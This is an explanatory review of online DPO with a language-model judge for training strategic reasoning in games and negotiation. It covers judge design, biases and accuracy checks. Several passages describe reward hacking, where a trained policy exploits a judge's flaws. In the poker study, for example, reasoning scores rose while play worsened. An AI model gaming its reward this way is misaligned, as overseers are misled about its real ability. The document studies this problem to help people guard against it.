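# Training strategic reasoning with online DPO and an LLM judge: the method, its transfer to games, and the risks of judge-based reward

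## What the method does and when a judge is needed

Online direct preference optimisation (online DPO) with a language-model judge is a way to train a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The model writes several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the judge, compares them, and a training step makes answers like the preferred one more likely. The updated model then writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Developers mostly use this kind of training to make models more helpful or less harmful. In competitive situations, such as a hand of poker or a price war, the aim is to improve strategic reasoning, which means making good decisions when the outcome also depends on what others choose.

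### Fine-tuning and preference pairs

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model is therefore a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the numbers inside the model.

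Pre-training on a very large body of text teaches the model to continue any kind of writing, including bad writing. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half its answers. Fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training, narrows the model's behaviour. It typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*).

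Imitation requires someone who can write a good answer. Comparing two answers is often easier, and the next stage of fine-tuning relies on such comparisons. A *preference pair* consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Suppose the prompt describes a sealed-bid auction for an item worth $100 to the bidder, in which the winner pays their own bid. One answer bids $100, which makes no profit even if it wins. The other estimates what rivals will offer and bids $70. A labeller marks the $70 answer as chosen. The pair records which answer was better, but not by how much.

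DPO trains the policy directly on such pairs. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one and measures the change against a *reference model*, a fixed copy of the policy. A setting called beta controls how far the policy may move from that copy.

### What makes reasoning strategic

Unlike the answer to an arithmetic problem, the right bid in an auction depends on what the other bidders do. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines strategic reasoning as the ability to predict what a counterpart will do, work out how that should affect one's own decision, and choose on that basis.

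In rock-paper-scissors, a player's *payoff*, the amount gained or lost when the game ends, can be set at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. A *best response* is the choice with the highest payoff against a given strategy; against a player who always throws rock, it is paper. Any fixed choice can be beaten, so a player who wants to be safe needs a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among the moves at random with set probabilities. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In this game's equilibrium, both players throw each move a third of the time.

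*Exploitability* measures how far a strategy falls short of that safety. It is the payoff of a best-responding opponent minus what the opponent would earn in equilibrium:

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = \max_y u(y, x) - v$$

where *u(y, x)* is the opponent's average payoff from playing *y* against *x*, and *v* is the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Take a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who has noticed this throws paper every round, wins half the rounds, loses a quarter, and gains 0.25 a round. Equilibrium play would earn 0, so the exploitability is 0.25. For a player who always throws rock it is 1, and for equal thirds it is 0.

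The right mix of moves depends on the payoffs. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock beating scissors gives the winner four points and the loser none, while paper beating rock gives the winner three and the loser one. The equilibrium is to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter of the time. A model that had only learned to randomise evenly would be exploitable in this version.

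Current models can often state the theory and still not act on it. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, gave six models a game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. Foster then raised one player's prize for matching on a particular action. In equilibrium that player still picks each action half the time, and the opponent should adjust instead. With the prize at its highest, the models, told to reason before answering, picked the better-paid action in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies. In many replies, they worked out the correct mix and then argued for a single action anyway. Even when the models had a random-number tool, an opponent who knew their habits earned about 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four of the six.

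A predictable choice does no harm in a single round against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy, but an opponent who learns the pattern can exploit it. When thousands of people use a model, its opponents have many chances to learn its patterns.

Preference training may make this worse. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had versions of one 70-billion-parameter model play rock-paper-scissors against a program that read the model's move probabilities and countered the most likely move. The pre-trained model lost 49.4 percent of its rounds and won 34.4 percent, a gap of 15.0 percentage points. The gap was 21.3 points after supervised fine-tuning, 34.0 for a version trained with DPO, and 50.1 for the developer's own fine-tuned release. None of that fine-tuning was meant to teach the game, so the result does not predict what DPO on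 strategic answers would do, but it is a good reason to measure exploitability after such training.

### One training cycle

In a competitive setting the cycle runs as follows.

1. **Pick a situation.** Two cafés on the same street must each set next month's prices without seeing the other's.
2. **Sample answers.** The current policy writes several. Because it draws tokens at random, the answers differ: one undercuts the rival, another holds its price because a cut would invite a matching cut.
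3. **Judge them.** The judge reads the situation and the answers, and scores or compares them under written instructions.
4. **Form pairs.** A preferred answer becomes the chosen one and a worse answer the rejected one.
5. **Update the policy** with DPO.
6. **Repeat**, with another situation and with answers from the updated policy.

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the smallest version of this loop, with two answers, and therefore one pair, per prompt. The loop's last step makes the training *online*. *Offline* training uses a fixed set of pairs collected beforehand, often from a different model. As the policy changes, more and more of those pairs contain answers it would no longer give.

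The method uses the judge only in step 3, to label each pair for DPO. A game's final result or a game-solving program could supply these labels just as well.

### Game results, solvers and judges

When a program can play a situation to its end, the result is the natural reward. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues for this reward because the game engine computes the outcome, play generates unlimited data, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the model. But games are in short supply, and earlier projects trained on a handful of hand-written ones. Li and colleagues had a language model write more, and kept a game only if it passed replay tests and matched a second, independent implementation of the same rules. This produced 26 new games, all built on three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting, and dividing resources. None of these templates fits the two cafés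 very well.

The conversational games that Wang and colleagues used also give a reward only when the conversation ends. Each earlier move receives a discounted share of it, so a bad move earns credit if the model goes on to win. Wang and colleagues judged direct online reinforcement learning too inefficient under these conditions and trained on recorded games instead.

Luck also makes game outcomes noisy. In *Game Arena*, a platform on which language models compete, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had ten models play poker, with 20,000 hands between each pair and 900,000 in total. They dealt every sequence of cards twice with the seats swapped, so that both models held both sets of cards. This considerably reduced the influence of luck but did not remove it. A label based on the outcome of a single hand is far noisier than these results.

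A solver, a program that computes equilibrium play or a close approximation, avoids both problems and can grade each move as the model makes it. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to imitate about 5,000 examples with solver-chosen actions. They then continued with reinforcement learning, comparing rewards based on the game's result with rewards based on a solver's rating of each move. The games were Kuhn poker, a toy game with three cards, and the somewhat larger Leduc Hold'em. A separate language model graded the written reasoning, but its grades did not affect these rewards.

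| Version of the model | Kuhn poker, average chips | Leduc Hold'em, average chips | Judge's score for reasoning in Leduc (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −28.8 | −47.9 | 1.16 |
| Imitation, then game-result reward | +10.7 | −72.6 | 1.47 |
| Imitation, then solver reward | +17.1 | −9.8 | 1.61 |

Each average covers seven or eight opponents, with 100 games against each, which is a small sample for poker. In Kuhn, the difference between the two rewards is small, and which one does better depends on the opponent. In Leduc, the model trained with the solver reward did better against all eight opponents, though it still lost to the solver itself. The game-result reward left the model weaker than it had been before training.

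Solvers need a formal game of manageable size. Dai and colleagues found that the method they had used for Leduc required too much computation for Limit Texas Hold'em, which uses a full deck, so they turned to a neural approximation. Language models can help formalize a game. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which a model translates a verbal description into a formal game for a solver. Somebody must still supply the payoffs. For the cafés, these would include how many customers leave at each price and how long the rival can afford to lose money, and the solver would calculate as if any guesses were correct.

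A judge can score any text as soon as the policy has written it, whether or not the game has a program or an agreed payoff table, and it can assess the reasoning as well as the move. *Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to assess reasoning because a win looks the same whether it came from a trick specific to one card game or from listing the cases and computing expected values, and only the second habit is likely to be useful elsewhere. The game result remains the basis of the reward, and GPT-4 adjusts that reward according to the quality of the reasoning. Judging cost about $100 per training run, with GPT-4 scoring only a sample of the games to limit the expense. Feng and colleagues call this negligible, but the roughly 30 hours of GPU computing per run might well cost no more at common rental prices.

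The larger drawback of a judge is that it makes mistakes. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer game outcomes to model judges because judges apply inconsistent standards and tend to favour long or flattering answers. The poker table shows that after the model was trained on game results, the judge scored its reasoning in Leduc higher, even though the model's losses grew by about half. If that score had been the reward, the decline would have counted as progress. Training can also teach a policy to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is known as reward hacking.

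A judge is needed mainly in open-ended negotiation, business decisions, and other competition where nobody can replay the situation or write down the payoffs. For a small poker game, a solver provides a better training signal. For cases between these two, combining a judge's opinion with a real result, as in *Stratagem*, looks safer than using the opinion alone.

### Where the method came from

The method descends from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017. People compare pairs of outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published Constitutional AI, in which a language model makes many of the comparisons by following a short list of written principles. Training on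 a model's judgements became generally known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

DPO followed in 2023, when Rafailov and colleagues showed that a policy could learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning stage. The standard recipe used a fixed set of pairs. In 2024, Guo and colleagues restored fresh sampling and had a language model label the pairs. Human raters preferred the resulting models to offline versions in about 66 percent of comparisons. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) later argued that asking an AI labeller only to choose between two answers limits what it can contribute.

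That work dealt with summaries and chatbot replies. Studies of games have mostly used policy-gradient methods, which are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust the probability of an answer according to its reward. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a common one. Very few studies combine online DPO, a judge and a competitive setting, so most of the evidence about the full method comes from studies that used only some of its parts.

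| Study | Training method | Source of reward | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Online DPO | Judge | Summaries, helpful and harmless replies |
| Feng and colleagues | Policy gradient | Game result, adjusted by a judge | Three text games |
| Li and colleagues | Imitation of a larger model, then policy gradient | Game result | Machine-written two-player games |
| Dai and colleagues | Imitation, then PPO | Solver or game result | Small poker games |
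| Wang and colleagues | Imitation, then PPO and a variant of it | Game result | One cooperative and one competitive word game |

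## Setting up the judge and measuring its accuracy

DPO trains only on which answer the judge preferred, so every wrong verdict pushes the policy towards the worse answer. The error rate depends on the judge model, the question it receives, the information that comes with the question, and the method for combining several verdicts into one.

### Scores and comparisons

A judge can compare two answers and pick the better one, or it can score each answer separately. Either method produces a preference pair, though scoring does so only when the two scores differ. When the policy writes many answers, scoring them takes fewer calls than comparing every pair. For eight answers, it takes 8 calls instead of 28.

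Scores often tie, especially on a short scale. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, can reduce ties. If the judge gives 60 percent to a 7 and 40 percent to an 8, the expected score is 7.4. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a study of how well models rate critiques of arguments, uses this method. A longer scale may cause other problems. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) trained judges to state how strongly they preferred an answer, and kept the scale to three steps because the numbers drifted to the extremes during training.

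Irrelevant features sway a judge more when it compares two answers than when it scores each one separately. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) added features that judges like but that do not improve an answer. These features flipped about 35 percent of preferences from direct comparisons and 9 percent of those from separate scores. Separate scores therefore look like the safer default for training, where the policy has many chances to pick up such features.

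### Writing the rubric

The simplest instruction asks which answer is better and leaves the judge to decide what counts. A rubric lists the criteria instead. Suppose a café owner is negotiating rent. The landlord asks for $4,500 a month, and the owner could move to similar premises for $4,000 a month, including the cost of moving. The landlord has mentioned that the unit next door has stood empty for five months. A short rubric for the owner's next message might read:

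1. Is every rent that the message offers or accepts at or below $4,000? If not, the total is zero.
2. Does the message make use of the empty unit?
3. Does the reasoning predict the landlord's reply, and does the offer fit that prediction?
4. Does the message keep the $4,000 limit private?
5. Does the message make the offer that the reasoning settled on?

*Write one sentence of explanation for each item, then answer yes or no. Each yes earns one point. Ignore length and tone.*

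A program could check the first item, and probably should. The second and fourth items are based on a theory of good bargaining, and a policy trained on this rubric will learn that theory even if it is wrong.

Adding detail to a rubric does not reliably make a judge more accurate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, spent six rounds adjusting a judge that rated the code in 54 software repositories from 1 to 5. Four rounds of tighter definitions, score caps and checking steps left exact agreement with the reference scores between 43 and 46 percent, no better than at the start. In the last round, Wahi changed only the output order, putting the explanation before the score, and agreement rose from 42.6 to 51.9 percent. The size of this gain is uncertain because it reflects a difference of only five repositories.

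Having the judge explain before it scores makes sense because a model that has already written a score tends to justify it, but this is not enough for every judge. Huang and colleagues found that asking for reasoning did not change Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of judges, and lowered Llama3-8B's from 68.8 to 58.8 percent. They then trained both models to reason before judging, first on 707 worked examples and then on verdicts with known answers. Their accuracy reached 85.3 and 84.1 percent, respectively.

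### What the judge sees

In the poker study by Dai and colleagues, the judge received the situation, the model's reasoning, its final action and an outside calculation of the chances of winning. Using separate prompts, the judge assessed whether the reasoning used game theory or rules of thumb, whether its facts were right, and whether the action followed from it. A designer who cares only about moves can hide the reasoning so that persuasive writing doesn't mislead the judge. But the judge then has to evaluate the move without the model's explanation, and the model gets no credit for sound reasoning.

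The opponent's hidden cards should normally stay hidden from the judge too. Suppose the pot holds 150 chips, calling a bet costs 50, and a player with the information available would win 40 percent of the time. On average the call earns

$$0.4 \times 150 - 0.6 \times 50 = 30 \text{ chips.}$$

A judge that can see the opponent's better hand may mark the call as a mistake because it loses 50 this time. Training on such verdicts rewards luck. The judge should know only what the player could have known, so it shouldn't see a landlord's private finances if the player couldn't.

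A solver's analysis is different because it supplies calculations that the judge might get wrong on its own. Dai and colleagues gave the judge solver figures for winning chances and likely hands, and told it to check the facts in the reasoning against them. But judges also defer to false analysis. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two runs of a judge that could inspect a database directly. In both runs, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. In one, it had also received a false note from a supposed expert, and it failed the work with a score of 0.70, compared with 0.99 in the other run. The judge's prompt should include verified numbers but not opinions about which answer is better.

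### One vote or several

Suppose a judge picks the better of two answers 70 percent of the time. Taking five votes and following the majority helps if the errors are independent. The probability that at least three votes are right is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.7^3\,0.3^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.7^4\,0.3 + 0.7^5 = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 \approx 0.84.$$

Now suppose the judge has the same 70 percent accuracy, but its errors are distributed differently. In a fifth of the pairs, the worse answer sounds more confident and the judge always picks it. In the other pairs, the judge is right 87.5 percent of the time. Taking the majority of five votes raises accuracy on those other pairs to 98 percent, but the judge still gets all the misleading pairs wrong. Overall accuracy rises to about 79 percent and cannot exceed 80 percent, however many votes are taken.

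Using different models as judges ought to help, but they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes from the average correlation between the judges' errors, φ:

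$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

With *k* = 9 judges and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18 effective votes. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have been right about 94 percent of the time. On two other sets of sentences, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on RewardBench, where the task is to choose the better of two answers.

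For training, the money for a nine-model panel is probably better spent on the most accurate single judge. Repeated votes from that judge can still smooth out random errors, and they are more useful if the judge sees the answers in the opposite order for half of them.

### Known biases and their remedies

Many judges favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on pairs of chat answers and showed each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19.2 points away. Repeating the same question does not reveal this bias, because a judge can give the same biased verdict each time. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for consistency across repeated runs.

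An overall average can also hide position bias, because a preference for the first answer on some questions cancels a preference for the second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with chance. But order had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately.

Estimates of how often a swap changes the verdict differ widely. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), swapping the order of two summaries flipped between 24 and 53 percent of four judges' verdicts. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that five newer judges, among them GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts. Better models probably explain part of the difference. The test pairs may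 explain some of the rest, since Lukassen and colleagues used answers that earlier datasets had already marked as preferred and rejected. According to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), order bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. Online training draws both answers from the same policy, so close pairs will be common.

The standard remedy for position bias is to judge every pair in both orders and treat contradictory verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of judge calls, and the tied pairs are lost to DPO because they have no preferred answer. Scoring each answer separately avoids position bias.

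Earlier judges clearly favoured long answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no such preference in their 21 judges, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. They used one set of instructions and ordinary chat answers, so the result may not hold for a policy that has learned to write three times as much. A word limit or a comparison of answers of similar length is a simple precaution.

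Confident wording still biases LLM judges. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to rewrite 504 research papers in a more confident and a more cautious style without changing the content. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words, and the confident ones contained 0.8. Six models then reviewed the papers, and confident wording strongly and consistently affected their assessments. Small changes in content may account for part of the effect, because an automatic check of factual consistency scored the cautious versions 0.895 and the confident ones 0.965.

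The judge's instructions also affect how much an assertive tone sways its verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of the verdict by almost nothing to 14 percentage points, depending on the judging prompt. This bias is a particular problem in games, because a good player is often unsure and says so. To reduce it, a designer can show the judge only the move and any numerical estimates, or have another model restate both answers in the same plain style.

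Tone is a greater danger with some cheap judges, such as typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted verdict instead of writing text. Lukassen and colleagues found them 37 times cheaper than current language-model judges, a useful saving when every training cycle needs new verdicts. But rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99 to 42 percent.

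LLM judges can favor their own output. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked judges whether code would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in an unrelated model's. It judged 97 percent of all tests correctly, so the ratio is probably large partly because it made so few errors on other models' code. Most other judges showed much smaller effects. In a separate test of instruction-following, the bias was worst when judges compared two answers directly, and using a panel of five judges reduced it but did not remove it.

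Some of this apparent favouritism comes from the difficulty of the questions, since a model that misunderstood a problem when answering it may misunderstand it again when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) replaced the judge's own wrong answers with other models' wrong answers to the same questions. About half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant against this baseline. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that labels also create bias. Judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another's, whoever had produced it. The self-preference disappeared without labels.

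The usual remedies for a judge's bias towards its own answers are to hide authorship and choose a judge from a different model family. In online DPO, the same policy writes both answers in a pair, so the judge cannot favour one because of who wrote it. The judge can still favour the answer whose style is more familiar, and over many cycles this would pull the policy towards the judge's way of writing. Authorship matters again when someone uses the judge to compare the trained model with other models.

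### How well judges agree with people and with each other

Raw agreement flatters a judge, because guessing would produce some of it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. If two outcomes are equally likely, 80 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Norman and colleagues report judges with about 85 percent agreement with human experts on chat answers and a kappa of only 0.48. Chance cannot explain the whole gap, since 85 percent on a two-way choice would give 0.70. The percentages leave out cases that the experts called ties, and the kappa values apparently include them.

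A judge's performance on one kind of task is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on chat preferences and second from last on questions with objectively correct answers. Four studies cover tasks closer to what a strategic judge has to do, though only two involve games.

Dai and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, scoring poker reasoning from 0 to 2 on each of three questions. As a check, they had GPT-5 also score the reasoning from their best system, which consults a solver while playing Limit Texas Hold'em. The two judges' averages on the three questions differed by at most 0.04. But all the averages were between 1.89 and 1.94, so two judges that gave nearly everything full marks would have agreed just as well. They also used GPT-5 to prepare 20 examples of professional-style reasoning, all of which received the maximum score.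 This shows that the judge rewards such reasoning, but not that it can detect a polished argument for a bad move. A small pilot set did include medium and poor examples, but they used it to adjust the prompts until the examples received the right scores.

Better evidence comes from murder mystery games, in which players question one another to find a killer who is trying to mislead them. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (Zhong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro) on 100 examples of each of two tasks, then compared their average scores with human ratings.

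| Task | Kappa among the judges | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the killer's actions and motives | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Playing a role in conversation | 0.47 | 0.62 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that judges and people put the examples in the same order. Agreement was lower for role-playing, where the judges had no reference answer. Most negotiation looks more like that task. For 14 percent of the role-playing examples, the judges' average differed from the human score by at least three points on a ten-point scale. An error of that size could easily reverse a preference pair.

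Wahi's code judge illustrates the danger of testing on the examples used for tuning. It gave the same score as the human experts 80 percent of the time on the 15 repositories used to adjust it, but matched the reference scores only 51.9 percent of the time on the full set of 54. The reference scores for the other 39 repositories came from a second model that Wahi had tuned to imitate the experts, so part of the drop may come from errors in those scores rather than overfitting. In one mistake that Wahi describes, the judge gave tidy code 4 out of 5 for robustness, while the human expert gave it 1 because it had a memory leak that would eventually crash it.

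*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* suggests that a modest number of expert ratings can correct this kind of error. The study fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B to predict an expert's ratings of critiques of arguments in fields such as philosophy and decision theory. Before training, the model gave a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 to 29 percent of the model-written critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless, and to 10 percent of the equally poor human-written ones. After training, it scored none of them that high. The model-written critiques had already passed a filter that used other judges, which probably made them unusually deceptive. On one held-out set, the error in ranking critiques fell from 0.111 to 0.076, and to 0.053 with longer training on only 262 critiques. The improvement persisted after rewording. The study did not train a policy against the improved judge, and it describes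 reward hacking as a likely major challenge.

### Checking a judge before training

None of these figures can replace a test on the intended task. The best test uses positions whose best move is known, but a judge is most useful where no solver exists. Developers can get around this by writing situations that resemble the real ones but have stated payoffs, such as rent negotiations in which both sides' limits are fixed and the landlord follows a known rule. A program can then calculate which move is better.

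1. **Split the positions.** Use one part to write the rubric and adjust the prompt. Keep the other part unseen until the end.
2. **Build pairs from the policy's own answers.** Label each pair by the expected payoff of the two moves, and leave out pairs whose payoffs are equal, which are common when the best strategy is mixed. If good answers are scarce, take a sound answer and damage it in a known way, as *BabelJudge* (2026) does to create pairs without human labels.
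3. **Separate quality from style.** Include pairs in which the better move has a short, cautious explanation and the worse move a long, confident one. Then exchange the styles.
4. **Run each pair in both orders, and send each prompt twice.** Lukassen and colleagues use such repeats to separate bias from chance. If 12 percent of verdicts change after a swap and 4 percent change when nothing has changed, the effect of order is about 8 percentage points.
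5. **Count unreadable replies as errors.** Wahi's early software replaced them with a middling score of 3. A judge whose rubric had been deleted then appeared more accurate than the original.
6. **Report accuracy separately for close and clear pairs, with a margin of error.** For a judge that is right 70 percent of the time, 200 pairs give a margin of about 6 percentage points either way, and 15 pairs give about 23. Compare the result with simple rules, such as always choosing the longer answer or the more aggressive move.

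If the judge does little better than guessing on close pairs, those pairs will add mostly noise to the training. If it fails when the styles are exchanged, extra votes will not fix the problem, and the designer needs to change what the judge sees or use another judge. A good result applies only to the answers tested, and the policy's answers will change during training, so the designer should keep some positions back to repeat the check later.

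## Where a judge's score departs from good play

A judge's score can reflect the argument for a move, whereas a game rewards only the move itself. Good arguments often accompany good moves, but a judge can score the worse move higher because it plays the game badly, has seen how the hand turned out, or lacks information about the opponent. In games with bluffing, good play also depends on how often the policy chooses each action, but the judge sees only one answer at a time.

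### Good arguments and good moves

In the poker study by Dai and colleagues, training on game results raised the judge's score in Leduc Hold'em while the model's losses grew. The model had learned to write like a professional but understood the cards about as poorly as before. Of the score's three parts, the grade for using game theory instead of rules of thumb rose from 0.95 to 1.89 out of 2. The grade for getting the facts right moved only from 0.86 to 0.88, and the grade for acting on the reasoning slipped from 1.68 to 1.66.

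By contrast, another version of the model played better after training, but the judge's score hardly changed. This version trained on the solver's ratings without first imitating expert examples. Its average loss fell by about half, from 47.9 to 23.6 chips, while its average score from the judge went from 1.16 to 1.15. A designer who tracked only the judge's score would have concluded that the training had failed.

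A model's written reasoning and the quality of its play can also diverge in chess, where an engine can rank every legal move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with engine-based rewards. When the model had first learned to name the best move directly, reinforcement learning improved its moves, but its reasoning often no longer matched the move it played. A judge grading that reasoning would have rejected many good moves. A model that had first learned whole sequences of moves played about as well, and its reasoning stayed consistent with its moves.

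Reasoning scores carry some information about play. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the judged quality of a model's reasoning before reinforcement learning helped to predict its performance afterwards. But they compared different models. For DPO, the judge has to pick which of two answers from the same model contains the better move, and the differences between those answers are smaller.

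Irrelevant arguments can also mislead a model. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) gave models 200 endgame puzzles with plausible explanations taken from other puzzles. These explanations lowered the probability that the models assigned to the correct move. The models were choosing moves rather than judging them, but a judge that reads the reasoning before giving its verdict could be misled in the same way. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) measures the strength of the moves through full games against fixed opponents and uses a judge only to grade the coherence of the explanations.

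### Judges that play no better than the policy

GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in the poker study, was also one of the opponents. The policy that had trained on expert examples and then on solver ratings beat it by 17 chips over 100 games of Leduc and by 21 chips in Kuhn poker. These samples are small, but they suggest that a policy can become a better player than its judge during training.

A weaker player can still be a useful judge, since recognising a good move is often easier than finding one. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini scored the policy's reasoning higher on average than its own, 1.61 against 1.52. But a judge can't recognise a good move when it shares the policy's misconception. Dai and colleagues describe a hand in which GPT-4o held a king and a ten, called them weak and preferred to fold, although those cards would have won about 60 percent of the time. A judge with the same belief would reward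 the fold, and training would teach the policy to fold good hands.

An outside calculation of a move's quality can correct the judge's score. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) gives judges of chess reasoning a summary of an engine's analysis, including how the move compares with the best one. Where such an engine exists, though, it can score the move itself, and the judge is needed only to grade the explanation.

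### Judging the decision or the result

Outcome bias is judging a sound decision to be a mistake because it turned out badly, and language models are prone to something similar. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models a choice between two tools, one of which had worked in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and the other in 50 to 70 percent. In one condition, the better tool had just failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh session of the same model read the lesson and the full record before choosing a tool. The fresh sessions picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when an irrelevant note replaced the lesson.

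Some of these choices were defensible, because a recent failure might have signalled a continuing fault. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Six models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed it clearly, while in the five Claude and GPT models it was small at most. Telling the writer of the lesson to assess the decision only on what was known beforehand reduced the rate to 7.5 percent. If judges behave in the same way, asking them to ignore the result will not be enough, and the designer should keep the result out of the prompt.

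Judging the quality of a decision makes most sense when luck or other players largely determine the result. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them and vote them out. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a player can decide badly and still win because their teammates are strong, and that a werewolf can survive by echoing the others while contributing little. The paper therefore uses a test built from more than 80 televised games between people. At decisive moments, a model chose what to say from nine options and decided whom to vote out. The reference answer was what the most valuable player on the winning side had done.

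This standard still depends on the result. A gamble that happened to work counts as correct, while sound reasoning by a losing player is never tested. The test does allow a comparison of how well models speak and how well they vote. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp both scored about 0.60 for speech, but GLM-4.5 matched the reference vote 54 percent of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 78 percent. GPT-5 scored 0.80 for persuasive statements and only 0.52 for weighing alternative courses of action. A judge's score for persuasive speech in such games may therefore be a poor measure of the decisions behind it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best speech score, 0.72, but it had also helped to write the questions.

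Unlike a judge's scores, game results require no theory of good play. Luck averages out over enough games, so results can show whether the judge's criteria matter. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, move at the same time and compete for 34 supply centres. A judge, Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages in 4,000 games between people for eight tactics. Its labels agreed moderately well with experts' labels on a sample of 128 messages. Li, Ng and colleagues then compared the use of each tactic with the number of supply centres a player gained or lost.

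| Tactic | Simple correlation with gains | Coefficient after including message volume and the other tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Discussing moves | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Sharing information about other players | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Giving reasons | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologising | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 | −0.05 |

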